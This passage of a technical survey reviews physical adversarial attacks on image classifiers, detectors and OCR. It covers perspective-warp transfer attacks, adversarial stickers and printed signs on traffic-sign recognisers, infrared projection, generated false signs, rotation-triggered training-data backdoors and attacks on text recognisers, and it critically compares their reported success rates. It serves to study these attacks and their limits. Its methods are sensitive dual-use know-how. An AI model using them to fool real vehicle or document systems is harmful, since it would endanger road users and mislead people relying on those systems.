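A 299-pixel image gives N ≈ 179, so the probability is about 0.0037 in each direction. Multiplying the two gives the 14 in a million mentioned in the first section. This figure depends on the pixel grid and would be a quarter as large if positions were in half-pixel steps. It shows that exactly affine maps are missing from the sample, but many of the sampled maps may still be close to affine.

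Mixing the modes helps. Averaged over eight networks, including ResNet-50 itself, the success rate was 73.6% with shifts alone, 75.2% with four parameters, 76.9% with affine maps and 80.7% with four free corners. The mixture above reached 82.9%. Mixing the modes in equal shares gave 82.0%, and a mixture weighted towards shifts gave 80.3%, slightly worse than four free corners alone.

### Comparison with other warps

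Liang and colleagues also compared homographies with warps that bend straight lines. A thin-plate spline moves a 3×3 grid of control points and bends the image smoothly between them, while an elastic deformation displaces every pixel by a smoothed random amount. The table gives the share of photographs that ConViT mislabelled when ResNet-50 was the surrogate.

| Warp used while computing the perturbation | Success on ConViT |
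|---|---|
| None | 13.7% |
| Elastic | 23.0% |
| Thin-plate spline | 37.5% |
| Affine | 41.3% |
| Perspective, four free corners | 49.3% |

With the mixture of modes, the figure for perspective rises to 54.3%. Liang and colleagues suggest that warps which bend lines distort objects and make the gradients unreliable. A more direct test of perspective was to draw four free corners and then set the two perspective entries, h₃₁ and h₃₂, to zero. This lowered the average success rate over the eight networks from 80.7% to 77.0%, about the same rate as for warps drawn as affine from the start.

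PIA narrowly beats the best earlier method, SID, which resizes and repositions the image and blends in parts of it. PIA averaged 82.9% and SID 82.2%, or 80.5% and 79.7% without the surrogate's own 100%. When MobileNet-v2 was the surrogate, the averages over all eight networks were 80.7% for PIA and 80.6% for SID. Five repeated runs suggest that PIA's advantage is real on some targets, because it was about two points ahead on three of the four vision transformers, while each method's results varied by about half a point between runs. PIA is also faster, taking 0.74 seconds per image compared with 1.22 for SID. PIA-Mix, which draws half its copies from PIA and half from SID, averaged 85.5%.

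Two methods that search for good combinations of transformations did better still, with averages of 90.9% (L2T) and 93.2% (OPS). They used up to 225 and 200 copies per round, respectively, instead of 20, and took six to eight seconds per image. Adding PIA's warps to their options raised both averages by about one percentage point.

Liang and colleagues also showed 100 of the perturbed photographs to Qwen2-VL, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, three models from 2024 that accept images and text. On average, the models failed to name the main object correctly in 75% of PIA-Mix's images and 66% of SID's. They report no error rate for the unaltered photographs, and a model may well answer "dog" where the ImageNet label names a rare breed, so the difference between the two attacks is more informative than either figure alone.

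All these tests are digital, and the target receives the image file without any warp. A success rate of 82.9% therefore does not show whether the perturbation would survive printing, a tilted page or a real camera. The perturbation might survive better than an ordinary one, since PIA's averaging is a form of EOT with jittered corners, but Liang and colleagues did not measure this.

### Tilting the picture instead of moving its corners

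Liu and colleagues obtain their homographies from a virtual camera. Their projection operator has a fixed focal length and two random parameters, the tilt angle α and the direction θ of the tilt axis. These determine the positions of all four corners, so unlike in PIA, the corners can't move independently. The operator then solves for the homography and fills any gaps at the border with a reflection of the image.

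They set the focal length to 1.5, in units where the picture extends from −1 to 1, and limit the tilt to 15° either way. If this is an ordinary pinhole projection, the camera is 1.5 half-widths from the picture, and a tilt of 15° about the vertical axis makes the near edge 42% taller than the far one. For a sign 0.75 m wide, the camera would be 56 cm away. The warp is geometrically consistent, but its perspective is much stronger than a driver would see.

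A local step stretches and shrinks blocks of the image before the tilt. It cuts the image at two random points along its height and its width, resizes the strips between the cuts by random factors, and rejoins them at the original total size. A slanted line bends where it crosses a cut, so the combined warp is not a homography. If bending lines spoiled the gradients, as Liang and colleagues suggest, this step should do harm.

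The combined attack, FRO, nevertheless did well when every method used 21 copies per round and ResNet-18 was the surrogate. Its success rate averaged 88.7% over the ten other networks, compared with 84.8% for the next best method, 80.6% for OPS and 77.2% for SID. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, FRO had the highest success rate without a tie on only one of ten targets. These results are for both operators together, so they don't show how much the perspective operator contributes. Liu and colleagues did not compare FRO with PIA, but their results suggest that part of OPS's large lead over PIA came from using ten times as many copies.

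### One perturbation with several labels

All the attacks so far look for a perturbation that does the same thing under every warp. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, choose a separate target label yᵢ* for each transformation tᵢ and solve

minimise Σ L(F(tᵢ(x + δ)), yᵢ*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, which is low when the network returns the label yᵢ*. One of these labels may be the correct one, in which case the perturbed image looks harmless to the network under that transformation. To make each effect hold for slightly different transformations too, they average the loss over a small neighbourhood of each tᵢ, as in EOT.

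Such a perturbation is possible because ordinary perturbations are fragile to changes of view. Let gᵢ be the gradient for view i, moved back to the original pixel grid. EOT uses what the gᵢ have in common. For fine patterns they have little in common, so an attacker can push along each of them almost independently. Suppose three views have gradients with unrelated signs. If each pixel changes in the direction that most of the gradients favour, the change agrees with any one gradient at three quarters of the pixels and opposes it at the rest. Each view then gets half the effect of a perturbation made for it alone, provided all the gradient entries are of similar size. With nine views, each still gets 27%.

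Tan and colleagues optimised perturbations for three ranges of scale, changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to 87.2% of images at about half size, 98.7% at about the original size and 99.6% at about one and a half times the size. A single gradient step had a success rate near 0.1%, so they needed hundreds of small steps. The network received the enlarged and reduced images at their new sizes. A system that crops a sign and resizes it to a standard input size would undo most of the change of scale, leaving mainly a difference in sharpness.

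They also tried three perspectives, with changes of up to 10. These were the original view, one with the top edge halved in length, and one with the bottom edge halved. The first three rows give the share of images that received the label chosen for that view. The last two give the accuracy on unperturbed images under the same warps.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 99.9% | 95.9% | 91.3% |
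| Top edge halved | 98.5% | 84.7% | 70.7% |
| Bottom edge halved | 99.1% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| Unperturbed, top edge halved | 72.1% | 87.8% | 79.3% |
| Unperturbed, bottom edge halved | 75.4% | 87.5% | 78.2% |

An attack of this kind fully succeeds only if all three labels appear for the same image. On ResNet-50, this must have happened for at least 97.5% of images. On ViT-L/32, a transformer that divides the image into larger patches, the figures are consistent with a rate anywhere from 34% to 71%.

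These warps are also far from a driver's view. One edge of a 0.75 m sign turned by 45° appears twice as long as the other only from about 0.8 m away. From 5 m, it appears 11% longer. The experiment shows that a network can respond to the same perturbation in three ways, but not whether a printed sign could cause different responses to the small changes of perspective that occur on a road.

Tan and colleagues also suggest a protective use. They altered photographs so that a detector found the objects at normal size but missed them when someone zoomed in. With YOLOv3, the perturbation hid 95.2% of objects at magnifications of 2 to 2.5, and the detector still found 99.0% outside that range. With DETR, a transformer-based detector, the figures were 53.8% and 77.0%. These tests also used image files, not photographs of printed objects.

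### Viewing angle as the trigger

In two later studies of digital 3D scenes, the viewing angle triggers the attack. Both use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, usually through nine coefficients per colour channel. In the CLOAK attack from *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), the attacker replaces the training images for certain viewpoints only, so the fitted scene shows adversarial content from those viewpoints and looks normal from most others. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) gives the example of a car that looks normal from every side at ground level but adversarial from above.

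Ordinary ink can't change colour with direction in this way, so these attacks threaten systems that train or test on reconstructed scenes more than they threaten cameras on a road. Lenticular signs, covered in the next section, are a physical counterpart that shows different pictures from different angles. On a flat matte print, only the homography, resolution and lighting change with the view, so a viewpoint-dependent perturbation has to exploit those.

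An attacker who can tamper with the training data can make a simple rotation trigger a misclassification. *Just Rotate it* (2022) adds rotated pictures with a false label to the training set, so that the trained network gives that label to objects turned by the chosen angle. It reports high success on German traffic signs and two other datasets, using angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 90° and altering between 0.01% and 5% of the training data. *BATT* (2022) trains the network so that only the chosen angle causes the error. The sign carries no sticker or pattern that an inspection could find.

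### Why one viewpoint is not enough

Tan and colleagues' objective lets the attacker assign the correct label to any view. An attacker who expects a test from straight ahead can assign the correct label to that view, and the altered sign passes. Passing therefore provides no evidence about how the classifier labels the sign from other angles.

More viewpoints help only if they are close enough together. Suppose the error appears within a band of 5° somewhere between −50° and 50°. Photographs from 14 random angles, the number of positions Feng and colleagues used for their stickers, would all miss the band 49% of the time. A tester would need 59 random angles for a 95% chance of hitting it. Twenty-one photographs spaced evenly 5° apart would catch it, but only at one distance and one camera height. A finer pattern could make the band narrower. On the example sign at 5 m and 45°, one more degree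 moves the outer edges by almost a pixel, enough to reverse the effect of the finest stripes. But an error confined to one degree would last only briefly for a passing car.

Rendering can easily supply many views, but Yuan and Zhang's reconstruction method starts from an "anchor" view for which the attack has already been optimised. A tester who finds an unfamiliar sticker on a sign doesn't know which view that is, and has to search the whole range of possible camera positions.

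## Traffic signs photographed from the road

A traffic sign fits the flat-surface model better than most things on a road. Official standards also fix its shape, size and colours, so an attacker who has measured one stop sign knows the others. The views are fairly predictable too. If a sign faces the oncoming traffic and stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the camera sees it 4° from straight on at a distance of 40 m, 9° at 20 m, 17° at 10 m and 31° at 5 m. On a straight road, steep views occur only in the last few metres, when the sign is large in the image and about to leave it. Bends, turns and lane changes add other angles.

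Systems recognize traffic signs in two main ways. In a two-stage system, a detector finds the sign, a program crops and resizes that part of the image, and a classifier labels it. A single-stage detector finds and labels signs in one pass. The best-known early attack on real signs targeted only the classifier.

### RP2 and the stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), a white-box attack that computes stickers for an existing sign. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

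λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(F(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)].

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term penalizes the size of the change, with weight λ. NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the sticker, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, which gives zero if the colour is one of them. The last term is the average loss J of the classifier F for the attacker's target label y*, over many views xᵢ of the sign.

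The average is a form of EOT. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views, while RP2 also uses photographs of a real sign taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Eykholt and colleagues add synthetic variety with random crops, brightness changes and other spatial transformations. They argue that simulation alone can miss physical effects. GRAPHITE's blue sticker, which failed outdoors, is an example.

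Each photograph already shows the sign from a particular viewpoint, so only the sticker needs warping. The alignment function Tᵢ applies to the sticker the same transformation that the sign has in photograph i. For a flat sign, the exact Tᵢ is the homography that maps a frontal picture of the sign to the photograph.

Eykholt and colleagues chose the sticker positions in two passes. They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised the sum of its absolute values, which concentrates the changes in the few places where the classifier is most sensitive. They then placed masks shaped like graffiti over those places and recomputed the colours.

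They attacked two small convolutional networks. LISA-CNN recognises 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The stationary test used 15 camera positions:

- 1.5 m from the sign, at 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°
- 3 m, at 0°, 15° and 30°
- 4.6 m and 6.1 m, at 0° and 15°
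- 7.6 m, 9.1 m and 12.2 m, at 0° only

An attack counted as successful at a given camera position if the classifier assigned the target label to the altered sign and the correct label to a clean sign photographed from the same position. This rule excludes errors caused by the viewing angle alone. In the drive-by test, a camera filmed the sign from a car that approached on a straight track from about 76 m away at up to 32 km/h, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame.

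| Attack | Classifier | Target label | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers reading LOVE and HATE on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | – |
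| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The stickers did not steadily weaken with angle or distance. Against GTSRB-CNN, they produced the target label in all seven frontal photographs and failed in three of the eight oblique ones, at 45° from 1.5 m and at 15° from 3 m and 4.6 m. They worked at 60°. From 1.5 m, the LOVE and HATE stickers failed at four of the five angles, including the frontal one, but they failed in only one of the ten photographs from farther away.

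Like the printed turtle, the stickers kept their effect over many views, but 15 photographs are too few to show how they perform over a car's whole approach to a sign. If the positions were random draws, an attack with a true success rate of 82% would succeed in all 15 about one time in twenty. All the positions were within about 1.6 m of the line straight out from the sign, and most roadside signs stand farther than that from a car's path. The stationary test included no oblique views from beyond 6.1 m.

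### What cropping and resizing remove

Later in 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on RP2's altered stop signs, and neither was fooled. They argued that RP2's test was easier for the attack than it looked, because each photograph was cropped to the sign and resized, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier receives the image.

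Geometry largely supports these claims. A tight crop removes any shift, and resizing the crop to a fixed square undoes the change of scale, including the narrowing of a turned sign. Together, these shifts and changes of scale are the transformations with four free parameters in the first section's table. For a sign turned about its vertical axis, only the perspective and the loss of detail remain. The near edge of a stop sign 0.76 m wide appears at most 14% taller than the far edge in 12 of RP2's 15 positions. In the other three, which are 1.5 m away at 30°, 45° and 60°, it appears 28%, 43% and 55% taller.

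The greater distance also removes little detail. With the 1,000-pixel focal length from the earlier example, the sign is still 62 pixels wide at 12.2 m. If the classifier then reduces every crop to 32×32 pixels, the photographs from 1.5 m and 12.2 m end up the same size and similarly sharp.

Accurate cropping helped the attack, but it doesn't fully explain the results, because the black and white stickers also fooled LISA-CNN in the three views with strong perspective. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every picture by hand to match the clean images they gave to RP2. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the share of target labels fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still mislabeled 90% of the randomly cropped pictures, and GTSRB-CNN mislabeled all of them.

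### ShapeShifter's attack on a detector

A detector such as Faster R-CNN does its own cropping. Its first stage proposes many boxes of different sizes and proportions that might contain an object, and its second stage labels the content of each box. Several boxes usually cover the same sign, and one correctly labelled box is enough for a detection, so an attacker has to make the second stage mislabel all of them.

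Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, did this by averaging the loss over boxes as well as over transformations. For each random rotation, shift, scale and background, they minimise

(1/m) Σ L(F(rᵢ), y*) + c·‖x′ − x‖²,

where r₁ to rₘ are the contents of the proposed boxes, x is the original sign and x′ the altered one. The detector discards overlapping boxes by a rule that has no useful gradient. At each step, Chen and colleagues therefore run the first stage, treat the surviving boxes as fixed and compute the gradient through the second stage only. They let the perturbation change the red area of the stop sign but not the white letters, so that people could still read it.

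They printed three conspicuous signs. One was meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and the third as anything except a stop sign. They photographed the signs indoors from the 15 positions used in RP2. The table shows the number of photographs in which the detector's most confident label was no longer "stop sign".

| Angle | Photographs | "Person" sign | "Sports ball" sign | Untargeted sign |
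|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 15° | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 30° | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 45° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three attacks failed at 60°. Chen and colleagues explain that they hadn't simulated the distortion caused by the viewing angle. The rotations in their optimisation turned the sign within the image plane, as rolling the camera would. Two of the attacks still worked at 45°, so some tolerance to tilt came from the other transformations. There was only one photograph at each of the two steepest angles, both from 1.5 m, so the table can't show where between 30° and 60° the effect usually ends.

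The detector made errors of some kind more often than it gave the intended label. It reported a person in 13 of the 15 photographs of the first sign, but a sports ball in only six photographs of the second, which it more often labelled "cake". Fainter versions of the signs were much less effective, and the faint "person" sign fooled the detector in two photographs.

Outdoors, Chen and colleagues mounted each sign next to a real stop sign and drove towards the pair from about 61 m away at 8 to 24 km/h. The detector found the real sign in every frame.

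| Sign | Frames | Intended label | Nothing detected | "Stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | – | 361 | 0 |

The detector labelled the "person" sign a person in 47% of frames, but it failed to detect a stop sign in all but one. One frame of the "sports ball" sign also received the label "apple". The detector had often labelled the untargeted sign a clock indoors, but outdoors it almost always detected nothing, and it reported a bird in the remaining six frames. A stationary test can therefore be a poor guide to the kind of error a detector makes on the road.

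This answered the objection that detectors could not be fooled, at least for an attacker who can read the detector's parameters. The attack transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them on the indoor photographs, and six found a stop sign in all 15 pictures of the untargeted sign. The "person" sign transferred best, but the other detectors still found a stop sign in between one and 15 of its photographs, depending on the detector.

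### Perspective in the optimisation, and false signs

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, accounted for perspective when optimising their signs by averaging the loss over random homographies and changes of brightness and size. Their system finds circular signs with the Hough transform, a classical circle-detection method, and passes each crop to a neural network at 32×32 pixels. The attack only needs to fool the network, because the circle detector uses the sign's outline and not the pattern inside it.

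They started from three kinds of picture: real traffic signs, company logos, and blank coloured discs on which the attack could fill in shapes such as a star or a heart. A logo or a decorated disc doesn't look like a traffic sign to people, but a network trained only on traffic signs has to classify it as one. For the road test, they printed two examples of each kind at 76 cm across and filmed them from a car approaching from 25 m away at about 16 km/h.

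| Starting picture | Target label, image file | Target label, random warps | Target label, road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 54.3% | 36.7% | 92.8% |
| Logos | 85.7% | 65.1% | 52.5% |
| Blank discs | 29.4% | 18.7% | 96.5% |

The random warps reduced the success rate of each kind of attack by a quarter to a third, or slightly more, although the optimisation had included such warps. Success rates on the road were much higher, partly because Sitawarin and colleagues printed only examples that had done well under simulated warps. They also left out every frame in which the circle finder missed the sign. If it found the sign in half the frames and the network gave the target label in 90% of those, the reported rate would be 90%, but the attack would have worked in only 45% of all frames.

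Selection also explains an odd result for black-box attacks. A second network, with the same kind of training but a different architecture, gave the altered traffic signs the target label in 6.1% of simulated views and 96.7% of road frames. The road figure is for the single best sign, whereas the white-box figure of 92.8% averages two signs. An attacker can print the best design, so the high figure describes a real threat, but it is weak evidence of how often such attacks transfer.

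Adversarial training on perturbations from the fast method reduced the attack's success rate under simulated warps from 36.7% to 2.5% for traffic signs and from 65.1% to 7.4% for logos. Sitawarin and colleagues did not print signs to attack the adversarially trained network.

### Lenticular signs

Sitawarin and colleagues also built signs meant to show one image, a harmless sign, to the driver and a different sign to the camera. These signs need no perturbation and no knowledge of the classifier. They use lenticular printing, familiar from postcards whose picture changes when you tilt them, which cuts two pictures into thin strips, interlaces them and covers them with a sheet of narrow lenses. Each strip is half as wide as a lens, and the viewing angle determines which of the two strips beneath it the lens magnifies.

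Their lens sheet has a full viewing angle of about 50°, so the two lines of sight have to differ by 12.5° to 25°. They photographed three signs indoors from 1.9 m away, at 8°, 25° and 33°. As expected, the picture changed between 8° and 25° and stayed the same between 25° and 33°. One sign changed from "turn right" to "turn left". The classifier classified each picture correctly with a confidence of 1.0, so a defence that only makes the classifier more accurate can't help.

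The required angle of 12.5° is a serious obstacle on a road. A driver's eyes and a camera behind the windscreen are perhaps 40 cm apart, so their lines of sight to a sign 10 m away differ by only 2.3°. To reach 12.5°, they would have to be 2.2 m apart at that distance, or the car would have to be less than 2 m from the sign. A sheet with a much narrower viewing angle might show them different pictures from farther away, but the picture would also change more often as the car approached. The demonstration is more relevant to vehicles of very different heights, or to a remote operator whose view differs from the camera's. For an ordinary driver and a camera in the same car, it doesn't show a workable attack at the distances where a sign has to be read.

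### Attacks published in 2025

Newer attacks are designed to be harder for people to notice. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) confines the perturbation to a ring along the sign's edge and leaves the number or symbol in the middle untouched. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers under 10% of the pixels on average. A network generates the ring's pattern, with penalties for colours and textures that stand out from the sign. Each optimisation step averages over four random views, which vary in rotation (up to 15° in the image plane), scale (0.9 to 1.1), brightness and contrast. As in ShapeShifter, the sign is never tilted away from the camera in these views.

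Ji, Hu and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 m, 1 m and 1.5 m, straight on and from 15° to either side. The classifier they had attacked gave a wrong label in 78.3% of cases, and three others did so in 43.3% to 51.7%. All four had classified the clean prints correctly in every view. The attack's success rate hardly changed with the angle but fell with distance.

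The steadiness across angles is unsurprising, because a 15° turn narrows a sign by only 3%. The distances are equivalent to longer ones for a full-size sign, but these are still short for a road. If a printed sign fills the width of an A4 page, photographing it from 1.5 m is equivalent to photographing a 0.75 m sign from 5.4 m. The ring on a 0.75 m sign would be about 3 cm wide. The example camera would record it as 6 pixels at 5 m and 1.5 pixels at 20 m, so the fall with distance is likely to continue.

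In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shine an infrared torch at the sign through a transparent film printed with small squares, which leaves nothing on the sign. People can't see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a colour shift, strongest in red, everywhere except in the shadows of the squares. The equipment costs less than 50 US dollars. The attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and it uses EOT to allow for changes in brightness, misaligned projection and changes of view.

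When the camera moves, the projected pattern changes in the image just as a sticker would. The mapping from film to sign is also approximately a homography if the lamp is small, so the attacker can place the torch to one side and correct the pattern for the slant in advance. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% (the best case, not the average) at various distances and angles and from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. An infrared filter on the camera would block the attack, but they state that many modern cars, including the Tesla Model 3, lack one. They also propose a method for detecting such patterns, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%.

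A third line of work makes a system detect a sign where there is none, as the logos in *DARTS* did. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, use a text-to-image model to generate pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that detectors identify as a particular traffic sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Their method, DiffSign, steers the image generator with a loss computed on the object itself, so that the effect doesn't end up in the background, and masks parts of the text prompt to keep recognisable features such as the word STOP out of the picture.

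DiffSign's success rate averaged 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign. Ma and colleagues report that this is about 3.6 times the rate of NDD, an earlier attack that also uses generated images, and 4.9 times that of a method that optimises individual pixels. They also found that generated images need fewer EOT steps to become robust. This is probably because image generators produce coherent shapes and large areas of colour, which survive a change of view.

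### Which success rates can be compared

The table collects the main physical tests. Distances are to the object the researchers used, whatever its size.

| Study and attack | Attacked model | Angles | Distances | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | Classifiers, cropped by hand | 0–60° | 1.5–12 m | 100% and 80%, target label |
| The same, from a car | The same | Straight approach | From 76 m | 84.8% and 87.5%, target label |
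| Chen and colleagues, "person" sign | Faster R-CNN | 0–60° | 1.5–12 m | 87% target label, 93% any error |
| The same, from a car | Faster R-CNN | Straight approach | From 61 m | 47% target label, over 99% any error |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, altered signs | Circle finder and classifier | Roadside approach | From 25 m | 92.8% target label, detected frames only |
| Ji, Hu and colleagues, edge patches | Classifier | 0° and ±15° | 0.5–1.5 m, A4 prints | 78.3%, any error |
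| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared | Classifiers and detectors | Various | Various | Up to 100%, best case |
| Ma and colleagues, generated pictures | Detectors | Various | Various | 83.3% average, false sign reported |

The stationary tests of the stickers and the "person" sign are the most comparable, because they used the same 15 positions and both counted target labels. But one model received hand-made crops, while the other had to find the sign in the whole picture. The edge patches' 78.3% isn't comparable with the stickers' 80%, because any wrong label counted for the patches and only one label counted for the stickers. For the same reason, the "person" sign's 47% on the road doesn't show that it is a weaker attack than the stickers at 84.8%. A driver relying on the car to notice a stop sign would be no better off with a detector that reports nothing than with one that reports the wrong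 label.

Averages over distance depend on how the researchers collected the frames. A video filmed from a car moving at constant speed gives equal weight to every metre of the approach. If the car slows down near the sign, the close views count for more. In RP2's road test, the speed varied between 0 and 32 km/h.

A common set of signs and views would remove many of these differences. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built such a benchmark, *REAP*, from more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. For each sign they recorded a geometric transformation and a lighting correction, so a program can fit any patch onto the sign with the right perspective and brightness. Their experiments suggested that patches are less of a threat than earlier work had implied, and that success in simpler simulations doesn't predict success under these more realistic conditions. REAP still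 adds the patch by computer, so it leaves out printing errors and the blur of a moving camera.

### Sequences of frames and remembered signs

A car acts on a series of photographs rather than a single one. In the road test from *DARTS*, the camera recorded 30 frames a second and the system classified every fifth frame, or about 34 frames over the last 25 m before the sign. Lu and colleagues had suggested that a majority vote over frames would protect a car, and Eykholt and colleagues also expect cars to combine classifications by voting.

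Voting across frames strengthens whichever label is already in the majority. If errors were independent between frames, an attack that works in 40% of frames would win a vote over 11 frames 25% of the time, while one that works in 84.8% would win 99.7% of the time. Voting protects against the fragile perturbations that Lu and colleagues tested but helps attacks like RP2. Real errors are not independent, since neighbouring frames show nearly the same view. An attack may therefore win every vote at one distance and lose every vote at another, and its average success rate over the approach doesn't show at which distances it wins.

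An attack that fails at 5 m can still be dangerous if it works at 40 m, where the car should begin to brake. A car that travels at 50 km/h and brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs 32 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before it starts to brake. To obey a stop sign, it has to recognise the sign from farther away than any of the stationary tests reached. The tests from moving cars included such distances, but the published results give only one rate for the whole approach.

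If a system remembers a sign from the moment it first recognises it until the car has passed, an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to succeed in every frame. The "person" sign would fail against such a system, because the detector recognised it as a stop sign in one frame out of 405. Even an attack that hid the sign in 99% of frames, independently each time, would get through 100 frames without a detection only 37% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants to plant a false sign, because a brief success at one distance and angle is enough for the system to store it. A system can make false signs harder to plant by requiring several consistent detections before it stores a sign, but an attacker could then hide a real sign without succeeding in every frame.

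Commercial systems do seem to work like this. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition of production cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular cars, but overall success rates were much lower than academic results had suggested. The team identified the systems' memory of sign positions as a probable major reason. High frame-by-frame success rates on research models therefore overstate how easily an attacker can hide a sign from a car on sale.

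False signs have done better than earlier attacks, with Ma and colleagues reporting success in 97% of cases when they tried DiffSign's pictures on the systems of two leading car brands, using two types of sign in different positions. In a driving simulator, the pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the earlier attacks never did. Two brands and two types of sign are a narrow sample, but the result fits the asymmetry that memory creates, since a picture by the road has to look like a sign to the camera for only part of the approach.

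## Printed text read by a camera

Phones photograph printed pages from much closer than cars photograph signs, so perspective distortion is stronger. Attackers can use printed text in two ways, and a change of viewpoint affects each differently. They can slightly alter the letters or the paper behind them so that a text recogniser outputs a word that isn't on the page. Or they can put legible words on an object so that a vision-language model reads and acts on them.

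### How a recogniser reads a line

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into characters. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, describe the usual steps. A program finds the blocks of text, straightens any that are rotated, cuts them into lines and scales each line to match the training data. Older systems then cut each line into characters and classified them one by one, while newer systems pass the whole line to a neural network.

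A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, whereas a line recogniser returns a string of any length and has no advance information about where each letter begins. Tesseract, the open-source system that Song and Shmatikov attacked, makes a separate prediction for about every third pixel along the line. Each prediction assigns a probability to 110 characters and a blank. To get the text, the program merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so that "s s – e – e e" becomes "see". Many such sequences produce the same text, and the probability of a text t is the sum over all of them:

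p(t | x) = Σ_a Π_i yᵢ(aᵢ),

where x is the picture of the line, a is one of the sequences that reduce to t, and yᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability of its i-th symbol at position i. An attacker who wants the text t* instead looks for the altered picture x′ that minimises

−c·log p(t* | x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²,

where c sets how much the false text matters compared with the size of the change.

This is harder than changing a single label, because the network has to misread the text exactly as the attacker intends, character by character. The network also carries information along the line, so its reading of a letter depends on the letters around it. A perturbation that turns "in" into "ex" in one word may have no effect in another, and the attacker has to compute a new one for each document. It helps the attacker that words that look alike can have opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire".

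Song and Shmatikov rendered 120 words in 16 font styles and tried to make Tesseract output a similar-looking word with the opposite meaning. They succeeded for 79% to 97% of the words, depending on the style, and for more than 90% in 13 of the 16 styles. They then altered pictures of 250 film reviews that a program had correctly rated as positive or negative. The program rated every review wrongly after Tesseract read the altered pictures, although the attack replaced only 1% to 2% of the words on average.

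These were white-box attacks on image files, and the perturbations did not transfer to other recognisers. One of them, OCRopus, first turns every pixel black or white, which removes almost all of the perturbation.

### White paper and thin strokes

Small changes to pixel values are harder to see among the colours and textures of a photograph than on a printed page, which has thin dark strokes on an even background. White pixels already have the maximum value, so an attacker can only darken them, and grey specks on blank paper are easy to notice. Lines of text also leave little empty space for an adversarial patch.

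Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, altered an image of the word "parts" until a recogniser output "port" or a similar word. On a white background the mean squared change per pixel was 55.8. On a grey background it was 15.5, or 72% less, because the attack had less contrast between the letters and the background to overcome. On a watermark, such as the grey "draft" that offices print across a page, it was 25.0. These figures come from one example, but in tests with five fonts, attacks hidden in watermarks also needed only about 40% of the usual change on average. All of these watermark attacks produced the intended text on Calamari-OCR, whose parameters the attacker could read.

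The watermark alone causes some of the errors. When Chen, Sun and Xu added an unoptimised watermark, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 100% to 7% for Courier, a font with thin strokes, and to between 53% and 77% for the other four fonts. An attacker who only wants the text misread therefore hardly needs an adversarial perturbation. The test with a chosen false word is more informative, because a plain watermark would rarely produce that word.

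They also moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the letter they wanted misread. The attack still worked on 36% to 45% of words in four fonts and on 83% in Courier, but it needed about 18 times the mean squared change. So a recogniser can misread a letter because of changes to its neighbours, though those changes have to be much more visible.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, changed only the background. They wanted to stop people from copying paid texts with OCR, so they attacked the network that locates the text instead of the one that reads it. Their method fills the page with copies of a faint, 30-pixel-wide square pattern. When the pattern darkened the background by 9% on average, the detector CRAFT found 3.9% as much text as on clean screenshots. Another detector, DBNet, still found 83% as much,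 but it also marked many areas that contained no text.

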